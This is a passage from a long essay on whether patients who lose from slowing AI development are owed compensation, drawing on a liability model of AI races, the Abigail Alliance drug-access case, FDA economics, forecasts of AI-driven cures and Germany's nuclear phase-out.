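People who oppose the compensation claim can reply that if those who restrict AI owe something to the people who would have gained from it, then those who develop AI may owe something to the people they endanger. Nozick's book supports this too. He thinks a society could allow a risky activity on condition that whoever does it pays either the people it harms or everyone it puts at risk.

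No AI company could meet the second condition if the risk were large. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and each of the world's 8.2 billion people would accept that risk for $1,000, which is very little for a 1% chance of death. The company would owe $8.2 trillion. Not everyone would ask for money, though, and the woman with the fatal nerve disease might pay for the launch to go ahead.

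The first condition fails for a different reason. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that nobody would be alive to receive the money after an existential catastrophe. The paper proposes that a company set money aside before deployment and become liable for an earlier event, such as deploying a system without an independent safety certificate.

The paper's model also explains why the fear of catastrophe may not slow a race. Let V be the value of the advanced AI, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to the company that comes second, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage that each company suffers in a catastrophe. If P is the extra liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system, the leading company gets

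(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + P) − I.

The company that comes second gets SπV − (1 − π)D. The leader prefers to deploy first when its own payoff is the larger of the two, which happens when V is above

[I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)].

The damage D drops out because both companies suffer it whichever of them deploys the system. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the second company would get a fifth of the value. Without the extra liability, the leader should deploy first if the value is above about $21 billion, however terrible the catastrophe would be. With a liability of $100 billion, the value has to be above $62.5 billion. The liability discourages a reckless launch even if the company never pays anyone, so it is more useful for preventing extinction than a promise to compensate the victims.

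Smaller disasters would leave survivors who could collect compensation. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules like those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for certain catastrophes, even if they had not been careless, up to a limit set by law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours this kind of liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. It reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that this expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks.

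The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed primary responsibility for most risks on general-purpose AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged the public most vulnerable. In aviation, medicines and nuclear power, the public is also vulnerable to risks for which others are primarily responsible, and safety standards and liability rules help protect it. Comparable rules for AI are at an early stage or don't exist.

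One reason for the proposed cap on liability is to keep insurance premiums affordable, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* considers worthwhile because advanced AI could bring large benefits to people other than its developers. If a disaster cost more than the cap, the victims would bear the rest of the loss. They would in effect be subsidising faster development, partly for the sake of the patients who need it. Those patients could still ask for compensation if a government slowed AI down, but they would be asking people who were already carrying some of the risk for them without being compensated.

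## Patients and speed: a court case on unapproved drugs and a 2026 essay on cancer

Dying patients have asked American judges to strike down a safety rule that kept them waiting for treatment. Abigail Burroughs, a university student, had head and neck cancer, and her oncologist wanted her to try one of two experimental drugs. She couldn't get into a trial, the manufacturers wouldn't supply the drugs outside one, and she died in 2001, aged 21. Her father, Frank, founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs. It sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In 2006 the FDA approved one of the two drugs, cetuximab, for her type of cancer.

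### A right to unproven medicine

Companies usually have to test a new drug in three phases before they can sell it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described these phases in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). In Phase I, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 80 people, mainly to find out whether it is safe enough to keep testing. In Phase II, they test whether it works against a particular disease, in at most several hundred people. Phase III involves up to several thousand. The Alliance alleged that the testing took nearly seven years for the average drug. It wanted companies to be free to sell a drug to terminally ill patients after Phase I.

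The FDA already let some patients have drugs before approval, provided the company was seeking approval and charged no more than its costs. The FDA could refuse if it saw no reasonable basis for thinking the drug worked. The Alliance accepted long testing for patients who had other treatments, but argued that for those who had none, the remaining steps could mean "a delay that is fatal".

A trial judge rejected the claim in 2004, but in May 2006 a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the patients, two to one. Judge Judith Rogers pointed out that for more than half of the country's history Americans could take any drug they could get, and that Congress had required proof of effectiveness only since 1962. The Supreme Court had assumed that competent adults may refuse life-sustaining treatment, and Rogers thought that people who may make that decision should also be free to try to survive. The panel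 sent the case back so that the FDA could try to show that its policy served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary, but it didn't order the agency to release any drugs.

In August 2007 the full court reversed this decision by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote for the majority. He applied a test under which an unwritten right is fundamental only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". He found that American governments had regulated drugs since colonial times, and had tightened the rules as they became better at judging safety and effectiveness. Without a fundamental right at stake, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its policy. Griffith thought that "protecting patients, including the terminally ill, from potentially unsafe" drugs was such a reason (quoted by the legal blog InsureReinsure).

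The Alliance also relied on an old rule of tort law that someone who intentionally stops a third person from giving necessary aid is liable to the person who needed it. The rule would apply to the gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The majority answered that nobody had shown the experimental drugs were necessary to save anyone's life.

Rogers dissented, joined by the chief judge. She listed personal freedoms that courts had recognised, such as marrying and having children, and complained that the right to try to save one's life "is left out in the cold", as California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* reported. Her complaint is strong because the majority asked for evidence that a dying patient can't wait for, and once a company has proved that a drug works, patients no longer need a special right to it.

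The majority was right, though, that the drugs were very uncertain. A Phase I trial with 80 people can't establish that a drug is safe, although the Washington Legal Foundation, which sued alongside the Alliance, said in *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs* (2007) that researchers had already established the drugs' safety. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that only about one in twenty cancer drugs entering Phase I between 2011 and 2020 won approval. Doctors and patients were also divided, and the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the National Organization for Rare Disorders supported the FDA in court.

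The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008. The appeals court had suggested that patients take the issue to Congress, and ten years later Congress passed the Right to Try Act. It covers people with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They may ask a company directly for a drug that has passed Phase I, and they don't need the FDA's permission.

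Very few people seem to have benefited from the act. The FDA's yearly summaries suggest that companies had supplied only about a dozen drugs under it by the end of 2022. The FDA was by then allowing about 99% of requests under its older early-access programme, so it was rarely the main obstacle. Removing a restriction helps patients only if someone is willing and able to treat them, and a company can still refuse a patient under the act. It often has reason to, since it may have made only enough of the drug for its trials, and it may worry that the death of a very sick patient will damage the drug's reputation. Insurers can also refuse to pay.

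### What slow and fast approval cost

Economists have tried to estimate how many lives the FDA would save by being more cautious or faster. In a 2008 paper, Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, so that it could decide sooner. They estimated what earlier access to new drugs was worth to patients and companies, and converted the result into years of life at $100,000 each, which gave a gain of between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. They estimated the harm from drugs that reached the market under the new system and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

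On these figures, faster review saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as it took. But the estimate of the gain is based on what people paid for drugs, not on a count of patients who lived longer, and the upper bound on harm may be too low. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States during its five years on sale. If only a tenth of those people died, and each lost ten years, Vioxx alone took at least 88,000 years of life. But faster review may have caused little of that harm, since a few more months of reading the same evidence might not have revealed the danger.

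The study also provides little evidence about the policy the Alliance wanted, because the 1992 law shortened officials' review of completed trials, whereas the Alliance wanted companies to sell drugs before most of the trials had taken place. Treatments used before trials were complete have sometimes badly harmed patients. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, mostly outside randomised trials. The treatment was gruelling and killed some of them. When researchers completed the trials, they found it generally worked no better than ordinary chemotherapy.

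Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in 2019 how much evidence the FDA should require for each disease. Regulators can make the mistake of approving a useless drug or of rejecting one that works. Under the usual standard for a trial, a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Requiring less evidence would let more useless drugs through but stop fewer good ones. The researchers weighed the two mistakes by how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found that the best standard would give a useless drug a 24% to 28% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the present rule.

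This supports the Alliance's view that dying patients should be able to accept weaker evidence than other people. It doesn't support dropping the later trials, because even a standard of 28% requires a trial that compares the drug with something else.

### From one patient's risk to everyone's

A patient who takes an untested drug risks mainly her own life, while a company that hurries to build a superintelligence risks everyone's. The FDA's rule protected the Alliance's members from their own decisions, so the dissenters could call it paternalistic. That objection hardly applies to a safety restriction on AI, which protects people from decisions that others make. If a government may stop a dying woman from risking her own life, it may presumably also stop a company from risking eight billion lives to help her.

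Someone who thinks Rogers was right doesn't have to favour faster AI either. A right to try to save one's own life doesn't obviously include a right to endanger strangers, so a libertarian could support both the Right to Try Act and a restriction on AI.

Early access to drugs also affects other patients, however. If patients can buy a drug after Phase I, fewer of them will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and later patients will wait longer to learn whether the drug works. But those later patients have the same disease and will benefit from what the trial finds. A healthy person in Lagos would get much less in return for bearing the risk that an American company takes with AI.

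The case also bears on premise 4, that duties to people who lose by a delay include compensation. The Alliance asked the court to stop the FDA from enforcing its policy, not to award money, and the United States has no general scheme to compensate the families of people who die before the FDA approves a drug. This counts against the premise, because societies have imposed medical delays for decades, knowing that some patients would die, without paying their families.

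One defence of not compensating patients for delays is that drug regulation mostly protects the people it delays. A woman who waits years for a heart drug has probably avoided several bad ones without knowing it. Slowing AI divides the gains and losses less evenly, because a patient with three years to live gains far less safety than a healthy 25-year-old. The FDA's practice is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against compensating people who lose by an AI restriction, though it does show that governments rarely think they owe compensation.

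### A patient who would rather wait

Some patients don't want AI development rushed on their behalf. In June 2026 Emma Pierson, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, published an essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has the same mutation, had breast cancer at 45. Women with the mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the essay.

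Fifteen years earlier, Amodei had worked on early screening for cancer and advised Pierson on how to enter the field. He later predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps reduce deaths from cancer by 95%. Pierson thinks that AI will contribute to a cure but is unlikely to bring one soon. She would welcome more powerful systems if all they did was cure cancer. She objects that they will change much else too, and that governments and companies aren't ready. She ends, "I will wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility and living with the risk, provided the time lets people approach the new technology more carefully.

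She is entitled to give up her own claim, but that doesn't change anyone else's. If a factory pollutes a river and one person living downstream forgives the owner, the neighbours can still ask for compensation.

Pierson also doubts that she is giving up much, since she wouldn't bet her life on an early cure. Someone with the same values who shared Amodei's forecast could find a delay much harder to accept. Pierson also has better alternatives than many patients. Surgery has already lowered her risk of ovarian cancer, and doctors can screen her for breast cancer and often treat it. A woman with a fatal nerve disease and no treatment gives up far more by waiting.

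Pierson is giving up her own claim, but she is also arguing for a policy. If she only declined medicines that AI had helped to find, other patients could still take them. Slowing AI makes those patients wait too. Likewise, a patient who campaigns for speed is arguing for a policy whose danger Pierson and her family would share. Neither she nor that patient can consent for the other.

Her essay is better evidence about what patients want. Bostrom's model implies that people who expect shorter lives should favour an earlier launch, and a campaigner for speed might claim to speak for the sick. Pierson shows that some people at high risk disagree, though one essay can't show how many. Someone who has just learned she is dying may also feel differently from someone who knows she might fall ill. If a government paid people for waiting, those who agreed with Pierson could decline the money, but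 their refusal wouldn't justify paying anyone else less.

People who have lost a relative to disease also disagree about whether AI will bring cures. Amodei, who lost his father to disease, expects AI to bring them quickly. The physician Emilia Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology, in *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, that she lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago. She reviewed the medical literature to see how far treatment had come since then, and she rejects the promise that superintelligence will cure the disease.

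### How much medicine needs the most powerful AI

If doctors could get the same cures without the most dangerous AI systems, patients would lose very little from restricting those systems. This is the weakest point in the factual part of the compensation argument, because nobody has measured how many medical advances depend on each kind of AI.

The forecasts themselves have changed within a few months. On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he accepted the complaint that Anthropic and its competitors had not yet kept their promises to benefit the world, and thought no other criticism of them was as accurate. By the end of the month he was forecasting that AI could help to cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario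 Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). In September he made this depend on using AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, as Sina (2026) reported. In November, Anthropic showed investors a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible, according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*

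The evidence so far comes mostly from the earliest stage of research. In September, around 950 AI agents searched an enormous DNA database, largely on their own, and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists don't yet know what it does (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). It is a real discovery, but CRISPR itself began as a puzzling feature of bacterial DNA, and researchers took decades to turn it into an approved treatment. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in August, no drug that its makers describe as discovered by AI has reached the market.

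In 2021 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow AI system, predicted the shape of every protein in the human body. Biologists had taken about 50 years to work out half of them. AlphaFold can't write an essay or run a company, and nobody fears that it will take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that such tools can speed up the search for cures without putting everyone in danger. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* likewise argued that curing cancer doesn't require an AI that can do everything people can.

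But the problem AlphaFold worked on was unusually well suited to AI. Biologists had spent decades filling a public database with protein structures in a standard format, and they could check AlphaFold's answers. As Transformer points out, no similar database exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, and knowing the shape of every protein wouldn't tell doctors why a tumour spreads. Pierson agrees that AlphaFold hasn't yet transformed drug development.

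This limits superintelligence as well as narrow tools. A system without data on how a disease progresses in living people can't work it out by reasoning alone. Someone has to collect tissue, and measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell change. Old laboratory records could help, but many are incomplete, and the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can put them all in order.

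More general AI would probably help most with choosing experiments and doing the laboratory work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company researching ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology because it requires constant small adjustments in response to faint signals. He thinks superintelligence, together with better hardware, could make robots that can do this work more realistic. Barnett's argument that general-purpose AI workers would help patients more than specialised programs is strongest here. A restriction that delayed capable laboratory robots by five years could hold back research on nearly every disease.

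Existing general models can do some of this work. Pierson's doctoral students used to write their own code to analyse medical data, but now they describe what they want in English and an AI writes it. They would keep this help if a restriction applied only to more powerful models. Researchers are also far from using everything today's systems can do, so medicine could keep improving for several years even if companies stopped making models more capable.

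The abilities that make a system medically useful can also make it dangerous. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) warned that advanced models can't yet produce miracle treatments and could create serious security risks if used to pursue them. Anthropic feared that people would use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so when it released the model in June, it at first stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. Pierson noted that this made Fable 5 much less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Narrowing a system to biology might therefore reduce the risk that it escapes human control but do little to stop a terrorist from using it. A medical exception to an AI restriction would have to specify who may use the exempt systems, as well as what the systems can do.

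Restricting only the most powerful systems, then, would probably harm patients less over the next few years than Amodei's forecasts suggest. Over several decades the loss could be much larger, since general AI might speed up the collection of data whose shortage now holds researchers back. Anyone claiming compensation for a short delay would have to show that existing models and narrow tools couldn't have produced the same treatment just as soon.

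### Trials, factories and the date of a cure

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of Phase I trials to approval. At that speed, almost any drug that reaches the market by the summer of 2036 would already have to be in human trials. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well as better AI.

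He is aware of this. In an essay on policy he predicted that many new treatments will "work really well out of the blue", and he wants regulators to approve the best ones more quickly. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't shorten the time needed to prove that it does. If researchers want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. She would rather see more early trials, and see them start sooner.

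Teslo is right about drugs whose benefits are modest or slow to appear, but a very large effect can shorten the wait. In 1998, doctors began testing imatinib in people with a form of leukaemia. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose, and the FDA approved the drug in 2001. If AI finds many drugs as effective as imatinib, some patients could have them about three years after the first human test. But Alzheimer's and heart disease usually develop over decades, so it might take much longer to prove that even an excellent drug prevents them.

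Researchers could also measure something that changes earlier than survival, such as a protein in the blood. Both Amodei and Teslo want better measures of this kind. But researchers first have to show that the protein predicts how long patients live, and the data for that come from ordinary, slow trials.

Even after a treatment is approved, patients may have to wait for it to be manufactured. In CAR-T therapy, a factory modifies each patient's own immune cells and sends them back. Taxiarchis Kourelis and colleagues surveyed American hospitals in 2022 about an FDA-approved CAR-T therapy for a blood cancer and found that patients were waiting around six months for a manufacturing slot. About a quarter of those on the waiting lists died or went into hospice care. A smarter AI could have saved those patients only by helping someone build more manufacturing capacity.

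How an AI delay affects patients depends on whether these steps take a fixed time or can handle only a fixed number of drugs. If every drug needs ten years of testing, a drug that researchers discover two years later also reaches patients two years later, just as it would with instant approval. But if hospitals can run only 100 trials a year and 300 promising drugs are already waiting, an AI that adds another 300 makes the queue longer without producing any extra cures that year. It would help only by picking better drugs from the queue. If it raised the share that work from 5% to 10%, the same 100 trials would yield ten successes instead of five.

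Who loses when governments slow AI also depends on how quickly patients can get an unapproved drug. Suppose the woman with the fatal nerve disease has three years to live, and unrestricted AI would find a treatment in six months, but a restriction delays the discovery by two years. At the average speed of testing, the drug would reach the market after 11 years without the restriction and 13 with it. She would die before either date, so the restriction would make no difference to her, though it would harm people who fall ill later. If she could get the drug at the end of Phase I, which takes a little over two years, it would reach her just in time unless the restriction delayed it.

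So the Alliance's old complaint and the new one about AI can concern the same lost years. A government that slowed AI by two years could give many patients that time back by paying for trials to start sooner and enrol more people, without exposing anyone else to the danger from AI.

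## Germany's nuclear exit: who was paid and who was not

Between 2011 and 2023 Germany closed all its nuclear power stations because of the danger of an accident. The state paid the power companies about €2.4 billion for part of what they lost. Coal plants replaced much of the nuclear electricity, and economists estimate that the added air pollution killed hundreds of people a year, perhaps more than a thousand. The state paid those people's families nothing. Germany is a useful test of the compensation claim because the closures are complete, a large majority in parliament voted for them, and economists can estimate what both groups lost.

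### From a three-month pause to a permanent exit

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the accident at Fukushima. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity to generate and required it to close once it had produced that much, although a company could transfer allowances to its newer reactors. In December 2010, a government that regarded nuclear power as a bridge to other energy sources increased the allowances enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average.

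On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered eight German reactors to shut down for three months, and none restarted. An industry report, World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016), called this reaction extreme and criticized the government for not seeking independent advice on whether the plants were safe.

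On 30 June the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted to take back the extra allowances and give every remaining reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022. The Bundestag's official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), shows 513 votes in favour, 79 against and 8 abstentions. According to *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, most of the opponents belonged to the Left party, which opposed the bill because it wanted a faster exit.

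After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy shortage, the government let the last three reactors run until April 2023. Some people still want to reverse the nuclear exit. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that reopening reactors would be feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

### The owners' claim

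Several power companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the 2011 law violated their right to property under Article 14 of the German constitution. In December 2016 the Court upheld most of the law, according to its summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The Court found that Parliament was protecting people's lives and health. It also found that lawmakers were free to respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger, because with such a risky technology, a change in how the public sees the risk can also be a reason to act.

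The Court also decided that Germany had not expropriated the companies, because expropriation means that the state or someone else acquires the property, and nobody had acquired the reactors. Germany had only limited what the owners could do with them, and German law requires compensation for such a limit only if it would otherwise place an unreasonable burden on the owner.

The Court found two such burdens. First, two of the companies could no longer use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. The companies had received these allowances in return for losing the right to run their reactors indefinitely. Second, some companies had invested in their reactors between 8 December 2010, when parliament granted the extra years, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Parliament had encouraged them to invest, and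 they had no reason to expect it to reverse its decision so soon.

The companies were entitled to no compensation for losing the 12 extra years themselves, a much larger loss. The Court treated the extension as a political gift for which the companies had done nothing in return, and thought they had not had time to adapt their business to it.

Parliament had until June 2018 to correct the law, and its first attempt failed. Under the new rules, companies could claim compensation only if they had tried to sell their unused allowances to competitors, without knowing what terms they would have to accept. The Federal Constitutional Court called this unreasonable in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). It also found that the new rules had never taken effect, because the European Commission had neither approved them nor formally confirmed that they didn't need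 its approval.

The German government and four energy companies settled in March 2021, ten years after Fukushima, without changing the reactors' closing dates. The government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* gives the total as about €2.428 billion. Dalton's (2021) *Germany / Government Agrees Nuclear Phaseout Compensation With Energy Companies* lists €1.43 billion for Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called the settlement "a conservative implementation of the court decisions" but acceptable, S&P Global reported.

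### The people who breathed the smoke

The best-known estimate of what the exit cost everyone else is in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. Deschenes (2022) describes their method in *Out of phase*. They trained a program on records of German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then used it to estimate what the plants would have produced if the reactors had kept running, and compared this with what happened.

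One group of researchers estimated that the exit cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 working paper had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Figures in Winters's *The Unintended Consequences* show where such a number comes from. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power nearly 300,000 German homes for a year.

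| In an average year | With the exit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 86 TWh | 139 TWh |
| Hard coal | 118 TWh | 90 TWh |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160 TWh | 154 TWh |
| Gas | 40 TWh | 32 TWh |
| Net exports of electricity | 17 TWh | 27 TWh |
| Deaths from power-plant pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear electricity, and it accounts for about 900 of the 1,140 or so additional deaths.

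These figures assume that Germany would have produced the same amount of renewable electricity without the exit. If the exit led the country to build wind and solar power faster, the figures overstate the harm. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the economists allowed for this. But the total cost is lower in the published study than in the working paper, and deaths make up most of that cost, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year may be too high.

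Other researchers have reached quite different totals. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths, or roughly 450 a year if that total covers 2011 to 2023. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts the number at 24,000 by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026).

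The 2002 law would have closed most of the reactors by the early 2020s anyway, so many of these deaths followed from parliament's decision to take back the 12 extra years. The Court held that the owners had hardly any claim to those years. That is sensible for companies that had been given the extra time only three months earlier. But if a man dies of a heart attack brought on by coal smoke, his complaint is about the smoke, and it doesn't depend on how long anyone had promised to run the reactors.

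The lowest estimate of the exit's yearly cost, €3 billion, is more than the companies received in total. If the exit killed 1,100 people a year from 2011 to 2019, the total paid to the companies equals about €245,000 per death.

### A broken promise and a missing proof

The payments to the companies rest on a real moral principle. If a landlord tells a tenant she can stay for ten years, watches her install a kitchen and evicts her three months later because the building turns out to be unsafe, he still owes her something for the kitchen, since he encouraged her to spend the money. The German state made a bargain with the companies in 2002 and encouraged them to invest in 2010, but it made no such arrangement with people living downwind of coal plants.

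But people can wrong each other without breaking a promise. The smoke injured people who never agreed to breathe it. The German constitution protects life and health as well as property, and hardly anyone thinks a company's unused electricity matters more than a life.

The victims' families can't prove that air pollution caused a particular death. Pollution makes heart attacks and strokes slightly more common, so a doctor can't tell which patients would have lived if the air had been cleaner. Deschenes adds that it is hard to attribute such deaths to particular power plants. In 1987 Germany's highest civil court refused to make the state compensate forest owners whose trees were dying from air pollution. They owned property, as Vattenfall did, but the pollution had come from countless distant sources, and the court left it to parliament to decide whether to pay them.

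The difference between the companies and the families is partly an accident, because it depends on whether the victims can be identified. If coal smoke left a distinctive mark on its victims' lungs, their relatives would have a good chance of winning compensation, though the deaths would be no worse. Not being able to name the victims gives courts a reason to reject individual claims, but a parliament can still help the group they belong to, for example by paying for better treatment of heart and lung disease near coal plants.

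Parliaments sometimes pay people who have no property claim. When Germany decided in 2020 to give up coal too, it promised up to €40 billion for coal-dependent regions, along with payments for older workers who would lose their jobs. These people knew they were affected and could put pressure on politicians, whereas most families of people killed by smoke don't know that smoke was the cause. This helps explain why politicians paid one group and ignored the other, but it doesn't justify their choice.

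A better reason for not paying is that the risk to each person was small. In a country of about 82 million people, 1,100 deaths a year means an extra risk of one in 75,000. Public decisions create and remove many risks of that size, and most people gain from some and lose from others. The same people also became safer from nuclear accidents, and Deschenes notes that 81% of Germans supported the exit in a 2015 survey. (Whether public support can cancel a debt is a separate question.)

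This reason is less convincing for someone with weak lungs who lives beside a coal plant, and for people in neighbouring countries, who had no vote on the exit. German smoke can drift into those countries, and they supplied some of the replacement electricity. The Court allowed Vattenfall to bring a complaint even though it belonged to a foreign state, partly because such a company had no other way to defend its interests within the German state. A Czech child with asthma had no more influence over the German government than Vattenfall did, but received no settlement.

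### Whom the people waiting for AI resemble

If a government restricted AI and followed the German example, it would pay AI companies and leave out the patients. If it urged a company to build a data centre and banned its use three months later, the company could claim the money it had wasted, like the power companies that invested in the winter of 2010. It could not claim the profits it had hoped to make from superintelligence, which are more like the 12 extra years of operation. Nozick's principle, if it extends to patients, leads to almost the opposite result, because it would compensate them and give nothing to a company that can still earn a living in other ways.

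The patients are in much the same legal position as the people who breathed the smoke. Their loss is statistical, and no law entitles them to a medicine that nobody has invented. The smoke's victims have the stronger moral complaint, because the smoke harmed them, whereas the patients were already ill before anyone restricted AI.

But delaying a cure can impose a large risk on some patients. If unrestricted AI had a one-in-three chance of saving the woman with the fatal nerve disease, and a restriction removed that chance, she would bear a risk 25,000 times as large as the average German's. The best moral excuse for not paying the smoke's victims, that the risk to each person was too small to matter, therefore doesn't apply to her, though she would probably do no better in court than they did.

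A few patients would be in a position closer to that of the power companies. A health ministry might promise an AI-designed treatment within a year and ask people to leave an ordinary drug trial to wait for it. If the government then banned the system that was to design the treatment, a patient who had left the trial could claim at least the value of her place in it. She would have given something up because of an official promise, as the power companies did in 2002. Most patients have only read forecasts by AI executives, which don't commit a government to anything. They would have to argue that it is unfair to make them bear the losses from protecting other people. The German rulings neither support nor refute that argument, because the Court was deciding complaints from power companies.

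### How far the comparison goes

Germany's reactors had been running for decades, and engineers knew how much electricity they could produce. Even so, estimates of the deaths per year from the nuclear exit differ by a factor of more than three. An estimate of the deaths from delaying AI medicine would be far less reliable, because it would depend on systems that don't exist and treatments that might never work. The true number could be close to zero or tens of millions a year. A German-style court would be even less likely to accept such an estimate as proof, and a parliament that set up a fund would have little idea how large to make it.

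The World Health Organization estimated in 2006 that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 9,000 people in the worst-affected countries. If Germany's exit caused 1,100 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident that deadly about every eight years to save as many lives as it took, or about every 20 years on Pineda and colleagues' figures. Some estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher, and a count of deaths leaves out the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their homes around Fukushima. But no German reactor had an accident close to that scale, and Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile.

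If they are right, people died from the smoke because of a safety measure that made the population less safe overall. A restriction on AI could fail in the same way if the danger was small or the delay did little to reduce it. But such a restriction could also be far easier to justify than the nuclear exit, because an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including the patients. Those who lose by a restriction that saves millions of lives could still ask for a share of the benefit, but they couldn't complain, as the German families could, that their loss had achieved nothing.

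Better planning could have prevented some of these losses, leaving no need to compensate for them. The Court pointed out that if parliament had set the closing dates in a different order, the companies could have used up their allowances and the last reactor could still have closed on time. Parliament could also have closed the dirtiest coal plants before the reactors. The reactors would have had to run longer, but many of the people who died from the smoke would have lived, and no one would have needed to identify them.

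## Brain preservation and other things that could be offered to those who wait

A patient who dies during a delay can't be compensated afterward, unlike Germany's power companies, which still existed when Germany settled with them ten years after Fukushima.

To help her, the people who impose the delay would have to provide something while she is alive. But a government can't know in advance who will die during the delay, so it would have to make the offer to everyone at risk, including people who will outlive the delay and people whom AI would never have saved. The same budget would therefore provide less for each person than if the government waited until after the delay, when it could at least see who had died, even if it couldn't tell which of them AI would have saved.

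It also matters what the offer does for her. In 1989 the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished compensation that gives people another way to pursue the same ends from compensation that helps them pursue different ones. If a new road cuts a swimmer off from her beach, the council could build her a pool or give her concert tickets. Goodin thought the second kind was inferior, even if it left the person equally happy. For the dying woman, another treatment would be the first kind, and money for a last holiday with her children would be the second.

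### Preserving people who die waiting

Brain preservation would be more like the pool, if it worked. In August 2026 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, proposed it for people who would otherwise die before safe AI arrives. The idea, also known as cryonics or biostasis, is to stabilise a dying person's brain before it decays and store it until someone can restore the person to health. Restoring them might mean repairing the brain or copying its structure into a computer.

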